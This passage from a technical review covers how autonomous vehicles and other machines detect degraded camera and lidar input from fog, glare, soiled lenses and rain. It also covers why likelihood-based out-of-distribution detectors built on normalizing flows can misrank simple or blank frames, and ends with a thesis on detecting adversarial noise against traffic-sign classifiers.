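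Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, measured how this affects an object detector. They recorded driving scenes in the CARLA simulator and released each one in clear air and at three fog densities. The table compares the signal remaining at 50 m, calculated from the formulas above, with their detection results. Detection scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 1.

| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar signal left at 50 m | Detector trained on clear images | Detector trained on the same fog |
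|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 100% | 0.692 | – |
| 165 m | 41% | 17% | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.2% | 0.272 | 0.647 |

Training on fog recovered nearly all of the loss. At 100 m visibility, the result was even better than in clear weather. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to the fog hiding background clutter while leaving every labelled vehicle visible, since none was more than 100 m away. The images were simulated, and real fog is less uniform. But the same foggy frame can be unfit for one detector and fit for another, so a monitor that measures only fog density needs a threshold set for the particular model that will process the frame.

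Light from a low sun scatters in the lens or on a dirty windscreen. This adds brightness to the image without weakening the light from the road, so the difference in brightness between two points stays the same until the camera shortens its exposure to compensate. At a quarter of the exposure, a difference of 60 grey levels shrinks to 15. Counting saturated pixels detects only the part of the image that has reached the maximum value, and the washed-out area around it is usually much larger. Glare depends on direction, so it moves across the image when the car turns, whereas fog hides the far end of the road whichever way the car faces.

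### Measuring sharpness, contrast and edges

Fog, mud and glare all lower quantities that software can compute without any training data. A common measure of sharpness is the mean difference between neighbouring pixels:

g = (1/2N) Σ ( |I(x+1, y) − I(x, y)| + |I(x, y+1) − I(x, y)| )

Contrast is often measured as the standard deviation of brightness divided by its mean. An edge count is the number of pixels where brightness changes by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 20 grey levels, the edge between the car's rear window and its bodywork is counted in clear air, where brightness changes by 60 levels, but not in 100 m fog, where it changes by 13.

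None of these measures has a value that always means the view is spoiled. A clear image of an empty motorway under a grey sky contains fewer edges than an image of a shopping street taken through a slightly dirty lens. Most methods therefore compare the current frame with a reference from the same camera.

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built a monitor for surveillance cameras that keeps a running average of brightness and sharpness over recent clean frames. It reports a covered lens when sharpness falls below 45% of the reference, mean brightness moves by more than 20 but at most 45 grey levels (on a scale of 0 to 255), and mean brightness stays between 60 and 120. A further check on a coarse grid rejects changes in lighting. Frames that raise an alarm never enter the reference, so a cloth left over the lens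 does not alter it.

The monitor reached an F1 score of 0.800 on 320 short sequences, half of which had a covered lens or a sudden change of scene. F1 combines the share of real events that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. The best simple alternative, which compared brightness histograms, scored only 0.023 lower, and the uncertainty interval for that gap included zero. The monitor had a clearer advantage in false alarms, which a simple comparison with a clean reference frame raised on 31.3% of the clean sequences.

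Ma and colleagues say that the rule covers a narrow range of events. Defocus, for example, lowers sharpness but does not change mean brightness, so the rule can miss it. On real surveillance video, the monitor caught 66.7% of the covered frames that met its stated conditions and 1.6% of those that did not. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of footage, but at the usual 95% level that result is still consistent with a true rate of one false alarm every three hours, which would be unacceptable for a fleet of cars.

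A car also lacks the fixed background that the method relies on. It compares its current view with scenery it has already passed, so driving out of a forest into open fields can look like a loss of sharpness.

### Classifying the tiles of a soiled image

Learned detectors are trained on examples of dirty lenses instead of using a hand-set rule. *SoilingNet* (2019), an early network for cars' surround-view cameras, located the dirt in the image because the clean parts may still be usable. Its output could start lens cleaning or lower the confidence of the perception software, which is less drastic than switching everything off.

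*SoildNet* (2019) divided images of 1280×768 pixels into tiles of 64×64, which makes 240 tiles per image, and sorted each into one of three classes:

- clean, with a completely free view
- transparent, where dirt or water affects the tile but some of the scene shows through
- opaque, where nothing shows through

Each tile was labeled according to whatever covered most of it, so a tile with mud over 45% of its area could count as clean. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) instead estimated how much of each tile was soiled. Training data was scarce because people have to dirty real lenses and then label the images. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) used a generative network to add artificial dirt to clean images and released the results as the Dirty WoodScape dataset.

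The full WoodScape soiling dataset has 76,448 images, but its owner, the car-parts supplier Valeo, released only 5,000 of them. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that the public images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames from one camera, and that the official split puts frames from the same run into both the training and the test set. A network could therefore score well by recognising a scene it had already seen. The researchers made a new split that keeps each run together, with 4,503 training and 497 test images.

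They then trained networks that classify every pixel, rather than every tile, as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best network reached 94.0% accuracy, and a larger version 94.5%, against 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. Beránek and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable, because Valeo trained and tested TiledSoilingNet on its full dataset. The easy classes also raise the accuracy figures. Clear pixels make up 39% of the public data and opaque ones 30%, while transparent pixels, which a person would also hesitate to classify, make up only 12%.

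### Judging whether the image is good enough

Soiling classes describe the lens but don't show whether the system's detector still works. A group led from the Technical University of Munich tried to estimate this directly for highly automated farm machines, which have to spot a person standing in a field. Its image quality safety model takes a camera image and estimates the confidence with which the camera can safely perform a given detection task. If the confidence falls below a minimum, the system can alert an operator or take some other action.

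*Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2024) reported a validation accuracy of about 90% for the first version of the model. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed. The model sorted them into safe and unsafe with accuracies between 97.6% and 98.9%, or roughly 18 to 38 mistakes.

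For a tractor, it matters which mistakes those were. Thirty-eight needless stops would waste some time, while 38 unsafe images passed as safe could hide a person, and the accuracy figure counts both the same way. The paper's abstract also presents the model as a safeguard against unseen, out-of-distribution images, but a test on five named conditions is weak evidence for that. MIRMI, the university's robotics institute, makes a narrower claim in *ICRA 2025*, a news item about related work by the same group. It reports about 98% accuracy "in predefined hazardous scenarios" and names the generation of realistic bad images as a main difficulty.

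### Lidar in rain, in fog and behind a dirty window

Fog droplets reflect light, which creates lidar points in empty air, and weaken the echoes from real objects, according to *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset of raw lidar signals. Typical lidars report only the two or three strongest echoes along each ray, so in dense fog they can report echoes from the droplets and omit a weaker echo from a car. Later software then cannot recover the car from the point cloud.

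A monitor can use the false points to detect fog, since a cluster of returns from air that should be empty suggests fog. The visibility at which they appear depends on the sensor. In outdoor measurements for *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, a Blickfeld lidar began to report them when visibility fell below 2,500 m and an Ouster lidar below 800 m. A Velodyne lidar reported almost none at any visibility, so this check would not work on it.

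Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, measured the lost echoes on a test road in Korea with artificial rain and fog. They drove a car with a 32-beam lidar past square panels, 60 cm wide, made of five materials common in road signs. The panels were 10 to 50 m away, rain ranged from 10 to 40 mm an hour, and fog visibility ranged from 150 down to 50 m. They drove past five times for each combination. The lidar lost the fewest echoes in light rain, followed by thin fog, heavy rain and thick fog.

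The material mattered as much as the weather. In heavy rain and thick fog, retroreflective film, which sends light straight back to its source, kept at least 74% of the points it returned in clear weather, while aluminium and steel panels disappeared completely at distances of 20 to 30 m. The simplest lidar monitor, which counts returns per sweep and flags a drop, can therefore mislead. On a road lined with reflective signs, the count could stay fairly high even though a bare steel barrier has vanished from the data. The study used one lidar model and panels, not vehicles, so its percentages may not carry over to other set-ups.

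A better sensor may not help much in fog. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) tested four lidars in a fog chamber. Once visibility fell below 40 m, their maximum range for a highly reflective target was well under 25 m. Their ranges differed by no more than half a metre, although one lidar was an older model.

Dirt on the lidar's window blocks the same directions in every sweep, while fog shortens the range in all directions. Software can record the longest recent return in each direction and flag directions where it stays short after minutes of driving. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) still called it unclear whether a lidar or a camera could recognise its own contamination. Research on the soiling networks has since partly answered that question for cameras, but there is much less research on lidar windows.

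### Where these detectors go wrong

A classifier trained on mud, water and fog has no class for frost or a cracked lens, so it has to assign one of its existing classes, which may be "clean". Artificial dirt adds training examples but not necessarily new kinds of fault. Hand-made rules have a similar limit, as the drop from 66.7% to 1.6% in the surveillance test showed.

The labels are another weak point. WoodScape's original scheme separates transparent from semi-transparent soiling by whether a person can recognise an object through the blur, which depends on the person and the object. Beránek and colleagues found 685 plainly wrong annotations, 519 ambiguous ones and about 1,375 images with inconsistent labels, such as a scene labelled transparent in one image and semi-transparent in another. If no image is counted twice, that is about half of the public data. They cleaned the training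 images but used the same test set throughout, so some of the remaining 6% error may come from the labels.

Developers can label a frame unfit when the detector's measured performance on it is poor, instead of asking annotators to judge it. Because these labels depend on one particular detector, retraining it would change the correct label for thousands of frames, as the fog table shows, and the monitor would have to be trained again.

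Image-quality scores are no substitute for this measurement. Panwar and colleagues ran foggy images through several dehazing methods, which try to restore the clear view. In the densest fog, a simple method from 2009 lowered the images' structural similarity to the clear originals from 0.662 to 0.623 but raised the detection score from 0.272 to 0.438. The method exaggerates contrast, which makes the images look less like the originals but gives the detector stronger outlines.

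A clear view can trigger a false alarm because an image tile full of cloudless or blurred sky has almost no edges, just like a tile behind a smear of grease. In principle, motion distinguishes the two, since trees and roofs pass through the sky tile when the car turns, while the greasy tile stays flat. But on a straight road the sky can fill the same tiles for minutes. Ignoring everything above the horizon would remove these false alarms, but the monitor would then miss dirt in the part of the image where traffic lights appear.

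Any monitor whose reference follows the recent past has trouble detecting slow changes. If thickening fog reduces sharpness by 1% per frame, only 22% remains after 150 frames, or five seconds at 30 frames a second. A reference averaged over the last 12 frames, the length Ma and colleagues used in their controlled tests, falls at the same pace, so the current frame always has about 94% of the reference sharpness, far above the 45% limit. Sharpness would have to fall by more than 10% per frame to trigger the rule. Keeping alarm frames out of the reference doesn't help, because no frame raises an alarm. A fixed reference, recorded when the lens was known to be clean, would show the decline, but the monitor would also flag every nightfall unless it had a separate reference for each kind of light.

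### Checking one sensor against another

A cross-check uses a second sensor in place of a reference. For example, when the lidar detects an object 40 m ahead, the software works out where that object should appear in the camera image and checks whether the camera detects it too. One missing detection means little, but if the camera normally confirms 90 of every 100 lidar objects and the share falls to 50, something has changed. The comparison needs no examples of dirt or fog, so it can also reveal kinds of degradation for which nobody has collected examples.

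The disagreement alone does not identify the failing sensor, and the lidar may have reported a patch of spray as an object. Comparison with a third sensor can identify the faulty one. Radar works well for this because its wavelength of about 4 mm is far larger than fog droplets, which are roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across, so fog hardly weakens its signal. Possenti and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that treats the radar as a fault-free reference for the camera and the lidar. The radar may not always be fault-free, though, since they also list water and dust on its surface among its known problems.

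Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026, *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*) tested a combined monitor on a ground robot in a tunnel that they filled with smoke. The robot estimated its position separately from lidar and from radar. For each lidar scan, the monitor computed 12 values, including the number and density of points, the age of the scan and the distance between the two position estimates. A network trained only on a run in clear air judged whether the recent sequence of values looked normal. If the sequence looked abnormal, or if the latest scan was more than 1.5 seconds old, the robot switched to the radar estimate.

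In one smoke run, the scans grew steadily worse and stopped coming after 130 seconds. The monitor switched after 78 seconds, 52 seconds earlier. Without the switch, the lidar-based position drifted thousands of metres from the radar-based one. Mukherjee and colleagues removed groups of values to see which ones mattered. The switch came only at 125 seconds without the point counts and densities, but at 78.27 seconds without the distance between the two positions. The cross-check between positions therefore contributed almost nothing to the early warning in this run.

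The experiment had only four runs, two of them in smoke, and no independent record of the robot's position. The lidar might have remained usable for a while after the switch. The monitor is also slow for road use, because each assessment uses 100 scans, which take 20 seconds at the lidar's 5 scans a second. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 500 m in that time.

Cross-checks cost money, take computing time and need accurate alignment. If a bump shifts the camera slightly, the projected lidar objects land in the wrong place and the monitor reports a clear view as spoiled.

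Comparing the camera with the lidar is least reliable when one cause blinds both sensors. Suppose each is blinded for 1% of driving time. If the causes were independent, both would be blind together for 0.01% of the time, or about a third of a second per hour. If fog accounts for half of each sensor's blind time, they are blind together for at least 0.5% of the time, or 18 seconds per hour, which is 50 times as long. At 50 m visibility, a car 50 m ahead keeps 5% of its contrast in the camera and 0.2% of its lidar signal, so both sensors may show an empty road, and the comparison would wrongly indicate that both are working.

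A detailed map could expose this false agreement. If the map places a road sign 40 m ahead and neither sensor detects it, the monitor can treat both as suspect, provided that the car's position is accurate and the sign is still there. Radar could also reveal that the camera and lidar are obscured, but it does not replace them. When Panwar and colleagues added simulated, fog-proof radar to a detector that combined camera and lidar, the detector's score in the densest fog rose only from 0.655 to 0.663.

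## Can a probability model of the training data recognise a strange frame?

The soiling networks in the previous section recognise only the kinds of dirt that people have collected and labelled. A density score needs no examples of bad frames. Engineers fit a probability model to normal frames, and the monitor rejects any frame whose probability density under the model is too low.

### Rejecting frames of low density

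Christopher Bishop proposed the method in 1994, in a paper on validating neural networks. A network's answers are reliable only where it had enough training examples, so he suggested estimating the density p(x) of the training inputs and rejecting an input x if

p(x) ≤ λ

Engineers can set a density threshold so that, for example, 95% of normal frames lie above it, which means the monitor rejects the other 5% by design. Lionel Tarassenko and colleagues used a density threshold to find masses in mammograms.

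Density is probability per unit of volume, so the probability of a small region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume. A region with high density can therefore still have a tiny probability if its volume is small enough. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and intuitions about volume in three dimensions can fail in 3,072.

Software works with the logarithm of the density, called the log-likelihood, which is in nats for natural logarithms and bits for base-2 logarithms. Many papers divide −log₂ p(x) by the number of values in the image and report bits per dimension. A higher figure means a lower density, so bits per dimension can serve directly as an abnormality score.

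### How a normalizing flow computes the density

A bell curve is too simple to describe street scenes. A normalizing flow begins with one and reshapes it. An invertible neural network f converts each image x into an array z with the same number of values, and training adjusts f until these arrays follow a standard Gaussian, in which every value is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood of an image is then exactly

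log p(x) = log p_z(z) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|, with z = f(x)

The term log p_z(z) is the Gaussian log-density of z, which for D values is −(D/2) log 2π − ½ Σ zᵢ². The other term, the logarithm of a determinant, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles distances in one direction, the images from a small region spread over twice the volume. The density at x is therefore twice the density at z, so the formula adds log 2.

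Calculating a general 3,072×3,072 determinant for every frame would be slow. Flows avoid this with coupling layers, which work as follows:

1. Split the values into two halves, a and b.
2. Keep a unchanged and feed it to an ordinary neural network, which outputs a log-scale s and a shift t for each value in b.
3. Replace b with b × exp(s) + t.
4. Add up all the values of s. This sum is the layer's volume term.

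The layer can run backwards because a is still available, so the same network can recompute s and t and undo the change to b. Later layers change the values that earlier ones left alone.

If an image has two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 1.2, and the network outputs s = log 2 and t = −1, the new b is 1.2 × 2 − 1 = 1.4. The Gaussian term for z = (0.5, 1.4) is −1.84 − ½ × (0.25 + 1.96) = −2.94, and the volume term is 0.69, so log p(x) = −2.25 nats. Glow, a flow that Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal published in 2018, stacks dozens of such layers and mixes the colour channels between them.

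Training raises the average log p(x) of the training images. Engineers can check the trained flow by drawing random values of z and running it backwards to produce new images.

### House numbers that score better than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a Glow flow on CIFAR-10, the small photographs of animals and vehicles from the confidence experiments described earlier. They then used the model to score images from SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers.

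| Images scored by the CIFAR-10 flow | Bits per dimension (lower = higher density) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Single-colour images | 0.589 |

The model gave the house numbers (SVHN) a higher likelihood than new photographs of the kind it was trained on, by more than one bit per dimension, although the house numbers should have had the lowest density. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits. The histograms show that the whole SVHN set shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers can't explain the average.

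The same reversal appeared when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833). It also appeared when they trained on celebrity photographs or on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested on house numbers. A PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one after another, and a variational autoencoder, which gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, showed the same reversal. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. A flow trained on house numbers correctly gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

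Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, because it was clearly larger for house numbers, while the Gaussian term was slightly lower, as it should be. They built a flow whose volume term is the same for every image, and the reversal persisted. For that flow they could approximate the gap in average log-likelihood as

gap ≈ (1/2σ²) × Σ α_c² × (V_c(CIFAR-10) − V_c(SVHN))

Here V_c is the variance of the pixel values in colour channel c, summed over the image, σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for z, and α_c depends on the trained weights. The squared factor cannot be negative, and house numbers (SVHN) have a smaller variance than CIFAR-10 in all three channels (49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2, and 53.6 against 68.1). The formula therefore predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever weights training produces. The two collections also have roughly the same mean,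 so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as the paper puts it. Moving all pixel values closer to mid-grey raised the likelihood of both collections.

### Why the blankest image has the highest density

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions reproduces the effect with no neural network at all. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) × log 2π − ½ Σ xᵢ²

At the all-zero point, the sum of squares is 0. In a random sample, each square averages 1, so the sum averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 78. The log-density falls by half the sum of squares, so a typical sample lies 1,536 nats below the all-zero point, with a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The all-zero point's log-density is therefore about 39 standard deviations above that of a typical sample.

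Yet the Gaussian will almost never produce anything like it. Nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre, in a shell roughly 1 unit thick, because there is almost no volume near the centre, even though the density is highest there. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it will almost never occur because there are so many more sequences with about 600 heads.

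The all-zero point can represent a uniformly grey frame, and the other samples normal frames. Reducing a frame's contrast to a fraction c multiplies its sum of squares by c², which raises the log-density by (1 − c²) × 1,536 nats. In fog with 100 m visibility, a car 50 m ahead keeps 22% of its contrast. If the whole frame's contrast fell to 22%, its log-density would rise by about 1,460 nats, or 37 standard deviations, and a monitor that rejects only low densities would rank it above every clear frame. The effect grows with resolution. For a 1280×720 colour image, which has about 2.8 million values, the grey frame's log-density is almost 1,200 standard deviations above a typical frame's.

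Real images are not Gaussian, but experiments show the same effect. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) averaged images of random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally all 32 pixels. As the images became simpler, their likelihood under a flow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose.

A density threshold on camera frames would therefore tend to miss black frames, a covered lens, defocus and dense fog, because losing detail usually raises the density. It would probably miss a largely saturated frame too, since single-colour images had the highest likelihood of all. It would catch strong pixel noise, which lowers the density. The simple brightness and exposure checks described earlier catch blank frames with a small fraction of the computation.

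### Rejecting densities that are too high

If a blank frame's density is suspiciously high, the monitor can reject frames at both ends. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a statistical test for a batch of M images:

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H | ≤ ε

H is the model's entropy, the average −log p(x) expected for normal images, which they estimated from the training set. To set ε, they repeatedly drew batches of M held-out normal images, calculated the left-hand side for each, and took the value that 99% of batches stayed below.

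With the CIFAR-10 flow, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. It was less effective on images that resemble the training data, rejecting only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even when each contained 150 images. A flow trained on celebrity photographs gave CIFAR images almost exactly the same likelihoods as new celebrity photographs, so neither this test nor any threshold on likelihood could separate them.

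Collecting ten frames takes a third of a second at 30 frames a second, which may be acceptable for fog. The harder problem is that the test assumes independent images, while ten successive camera frames are nearly identical. The average of ten independent scores varies only about a third as much as a single score, and ε is set for that narrow spread. If all ten frames were identical, their average would vary as much as a single score, and with normally distributed scores the false alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 40%. Drawing the calibration batches from consecutive video would address this, but would lose most of the benefit of batching.

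### Subtracting the complexity of the image

Serrà and colleagues found that the likelihood depends mostly on how complicated an image is. They measured complexity as L(x), the size of the image after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, L(x) and the log-likelihood had a correlation below −0.9, so ranking images by compressed file size would detect OOD images about as well, or as badly, as the density does. Their corrected score subtracts one from the other:

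S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S means a more abnormal image. A single-colour image takes about 0.6 bits per dimension under the flow and compresses to almost nothing, so S ≈ 0.6. A photograph like the training data might need 3.4 bits under the flow but 4.4 with a general-purpose compressor, so S = −1. The flow should need fewer bits than the compressor only for the kind of image it has learned.

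Serrà and colleagues tested this with a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| OOD images | Density alone | With complexity correction |
|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
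| CIFAR-10 test images (not OOD) | 0.564 | 0.618 |

An AUROC of 0.083 is far worse than chance, because the density model usually scores the house numbers as more normal than the photographs. The correction fixes this without spoiling the detection of noise.

The normal images in this test were the flow's own training images. New CIFAR-10 photographs (last row) should score 0.5 against them but reach 0.618, so the corrected score partly separates images the flow has trained on from images it hasn't. The 0.716 for TinyImageNet is less impressive against that baseline. Engineers should therefore set thresholds with held-out normal frames. With a PixelCNN++ model, the correction lowered the TinyImageNet result from 0.642 to 0.589.

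None of the 12 image collections Serrà and colleagues used shows a familiar scene under fog or glare. Mild fog lowers both terms of S, and the CIFAR-100 results suggest that small differences from the training data are hard to detect.

### Comparing two models

The complexity correction belongs to a larger family, the likelihood ratios. These compare the model of normal frames with a reference model r:

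ratio = log p(x) − log r(x)

The monitor rejects a frame if the ratio is low. If the reference is a compressor, this is the complexity correction with its sign reversed. Jie Ren and colleagues (2019) instead trained the reference on randomly altered copies of the training images, which keep the background statistics but lose much of the content. Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) trained theirs on 80 million small images of all kinds. Serrà and colleagues object that Ren's method adds two settings to tune and works only if both models capture the background equally well.

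Thresholding density alone is also equivalent to thresholding a likelihood ratio, with a reference model that gives every possible input the same density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the likelihood is the optimal detector if OOD data are uniformly distributed. Uniformly distributed pixel values look like television static, the kind of random noise on which density alone scored 1.000. Broken and blinded cameras seldom produce static. They produce black, blurred or washed-out frames, and a detector that is optimal for static can be useless on these.

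Engineers could train the reference model on black, blurred and washed-out frames. This should work for the faults they include, but it loses the main advantage of density scores, which is that they don't require collecting bad frames.

### Why even a perfect density would not be enough

Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the units of measurement. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) build their argument on this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Re-encoding a frame squeezes some values together and spreads others apart, which changes the density even if no information is lost.

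Tone mapping in a camera's image processor can change which pixels have the higher probability density. Suppose raw brightness x runs from 0 to 1 and has density ¾ x^(−1/4), so that dark pixels are common. A dark pixel with x = 0.01 then has a density of 2.37 and a bright one with x = 0.81 has 0.79. If the processor stores u = √x, the density of u is 1.5 √u, which gives 0.47 for the dark pixel and 1.42 for the bright one. The dark pixel's density is three times the bright one's in the raw data but only a third of it after tone mapping, although both sets of densities are correct. A monitor that reads raw values could therefore flag a frame that a monitor reading processed values accepts, or the reverse.

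Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, an invertible change of encoding can turn any distribution into a uniform one, where every point has density 1. A density threshold then cannot separate any two frames, and the typicality test accepts all of them. Other encodings can give each frame any density an adversary chooses. They conclude that a density score always contains a hidden assumption about the encoding, and that designers should state their prior knowledge explicitly.

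Le Lan and Dinh's argument depends on the claim that a verdict on a frame should not change with the frame's encoding. They defend this by analogy with classification. With unlimited data, a classifier would learn the right answer from either raw or processed images, whereas densities would still depend on the encoding. Pixel values are arguably not an arbitrary encoding, since frames with similar values do look similar. That is a fair objection in practice, but it relies on the sort of prior knowledge that Le Lan and Dinh want made explicit. Their proof also doesn't establish how often ordinary encodings cause trouble.

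Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, locate the problem in the data. Let P be the distribution of normal frames, Q the distribution of OOD frames, and P_θ the model. The average log-likelihood of the OOD frames is

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q)

KL(Q‖P_θ), the quantity the monitor needs, measures how far the OOD frames are from the model. H(Q), the entropy of the OOD frames, measures how varied they are. If they are much less varied than normal frames, the entropy term can outweigh the distance.

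For example, suppose the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian models normal frames perfectly and the OOD frames have half the normal contrast. The OOD frames' KL divergence from the model is 977 nats, which lowers their score, as it should. But their entropy is 2,129 nats lower than that of normal frames, which raises their score. On average, they therefore score 1,152 nats higher than normal frames. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also give a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality, which implies here that a randomly chosen low-contrast frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one at least 99.8% of the time.

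In a likelihood ratio, both models' averages contain the same −H(Q), so it cancels:

E_Q[log p_θ(x) − log r(x)] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) + KL(Q‖R)

R is the reference model's distribution. The typicality test accounts only for the entropy of normal frames, so it can miss out-of-distribution frames whose distance and entropy happen to add up to the value for normal frames, as in the celebrity case.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report an objection by Lily Zhang and colleagues, who argue that a perfect model would not fail on house numbers. If no house number could ever appear among the CIFAR-10 photographs, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. Real flows give them high densities, so real flows must fit badly there. This seems right for house numbers, but it is less reassuring for foggy or dark frames, because normal driving data contain some of these and even a perfect model would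 have to give them some density.

### What has changed since 2024

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains the reversal through local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways an image can change and remain plausible under the model. A plain image can change in only a few ways, so its region of high density is extremely thin and contains little probability. The proposed detector accepts an image only if its density and local dimension both exceed their thresholds. This detector clearly outperformed density alone. For diffusion models, its dimension estimates differ widely from those of established methods, but it probably still works because it needs only the ranking of images.

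Diffusion models have largely replaced flows for generating images. Training adds Gaussian noise of many strengths to images, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed in small steps. Running these steps in reverse turns an image into noise, much like a flow with very many layers, and adding up the volume changes gives a log-likelihood. Some versions calculate a bound on the log-likelihood from the prediction errors at each noise strength. (Monitors can also use these models to rebuild a frame, which gives a reconstruction score.) The entropy formula applies to any probability density, so replacing the flow with a better generator does not remove the problem. Järve and colleagues asked whether pixels cause the problem, and trained a diffusion model on the internal representations of an image classifier. This deliberately chooses an encoding, in Le Lan and Dinh's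 terms. Other monitors fit simpler densities to such representations.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, target the entropy term directly. If OOD images score too well because they are too simple, adding noise should lower their scores. They first added noise only to the house numbers, and the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 flow rose to nearly 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 grey levels, similar to the noise of a real sensor. A camera that raises its gain at dusk could therefore shift a density score considerably, though they did not test cameras.

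A deployed monitor doesn't know which frames are OOD, so their method lets a second network decide how much noise to add:

1. A pretrained image network converts the frame into a list of features.
2. The software finds the most similar stored training image and records the similarity λ, which is 1 for a perfect match.
3. It adds noise with standard deviation (1 − λ) × α to the frame, where α is a fixed setting.
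4. The flow scores the noisy frame, and a low likelihood means OOD.

This put the likelihoods in the right order across ten pairs of datasets. But the method worked about equally well when Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the frame. The flow then measures only the strength of the noise, which depends entirely on λ. They treat λ as a control signal and not as a score, but in the noise-only version λ alone separates familiar frames from strange ones, so a monitor could just compare λ with a threshold and leave out the flow.

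Recent methods tend to take more than one number from a model. *DUO* (2026) uses two readouts from a diffusion model. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the typicality test, the complexity correction and the likelihood ratios are all weakened by compressing the model's response into one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the response of every part of a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a density from sums and products of simple distributions. Like the typicality test, it judges batches of images, so it would have the same difficulty with successive video frames.

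### A flow as a monitor for traffic signs

Few studies have tested density scores as monitors for driving software. One is *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in which Gasimov (2026) ran a Glow flow alongside traffic-sign classifiers. He trained the flow only on clean sign images, with no examples of attacks.

He compared a flow that received only the three colour channels with one that also received the feature maps from the classifier's first layer, which added between 24 and 100 channels. He hoped the features would reveal changes in meaning that pixel statistics miss.

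The test images contained adversarial noise, which an attacker calculates from the classifier's own weights to cause a wrong answer. Gasimov tested all 72 combinations of three attack algorithms, six classifiers and four sign collections (German, American, Slovenian and computer-generated). The classifiers lost almost all their accuracy under APGD, the strongest attack. On the German signs, for example, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 3.4%. The table gives AUROC for detecting the same attack on ResNet18.

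| Sign collection | Flow on pixels | Flow on pixels and features | Classifier's top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (United States) | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.816 |
| GTSRB (Germany) | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.498 |
| DFG (Slovenia) | 0.801 | 0.979 | 0.420 |
| Synset (computer-generated) | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.324 |

Because the attack produces confident mistakes, the classifier's own confidence was worse than chance on three of the four datasets, though only slightly worse on the German signs. The pixel flow did much better, with an AUROC against APGD between 0.801 and 0.992 across all classifiers and datasets.

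In Gasimov's results, the flow with features has a higher AUROC than the pixel flow in 39 of the 72 combinations, including 30 of the 36 on the American and Slovenian signs, while the pixel flow does better in all 18 on the German ones. These results don't support his conclusion that the pixel flow is strictly superior. He explains the supposed inferiority of the flow with features by saying that a successful attack makes the features look like those of a genuine sign of the wrong class. This may well apply to deep layers, where detection did get worse, but the comparison between the two flows used the first layer.

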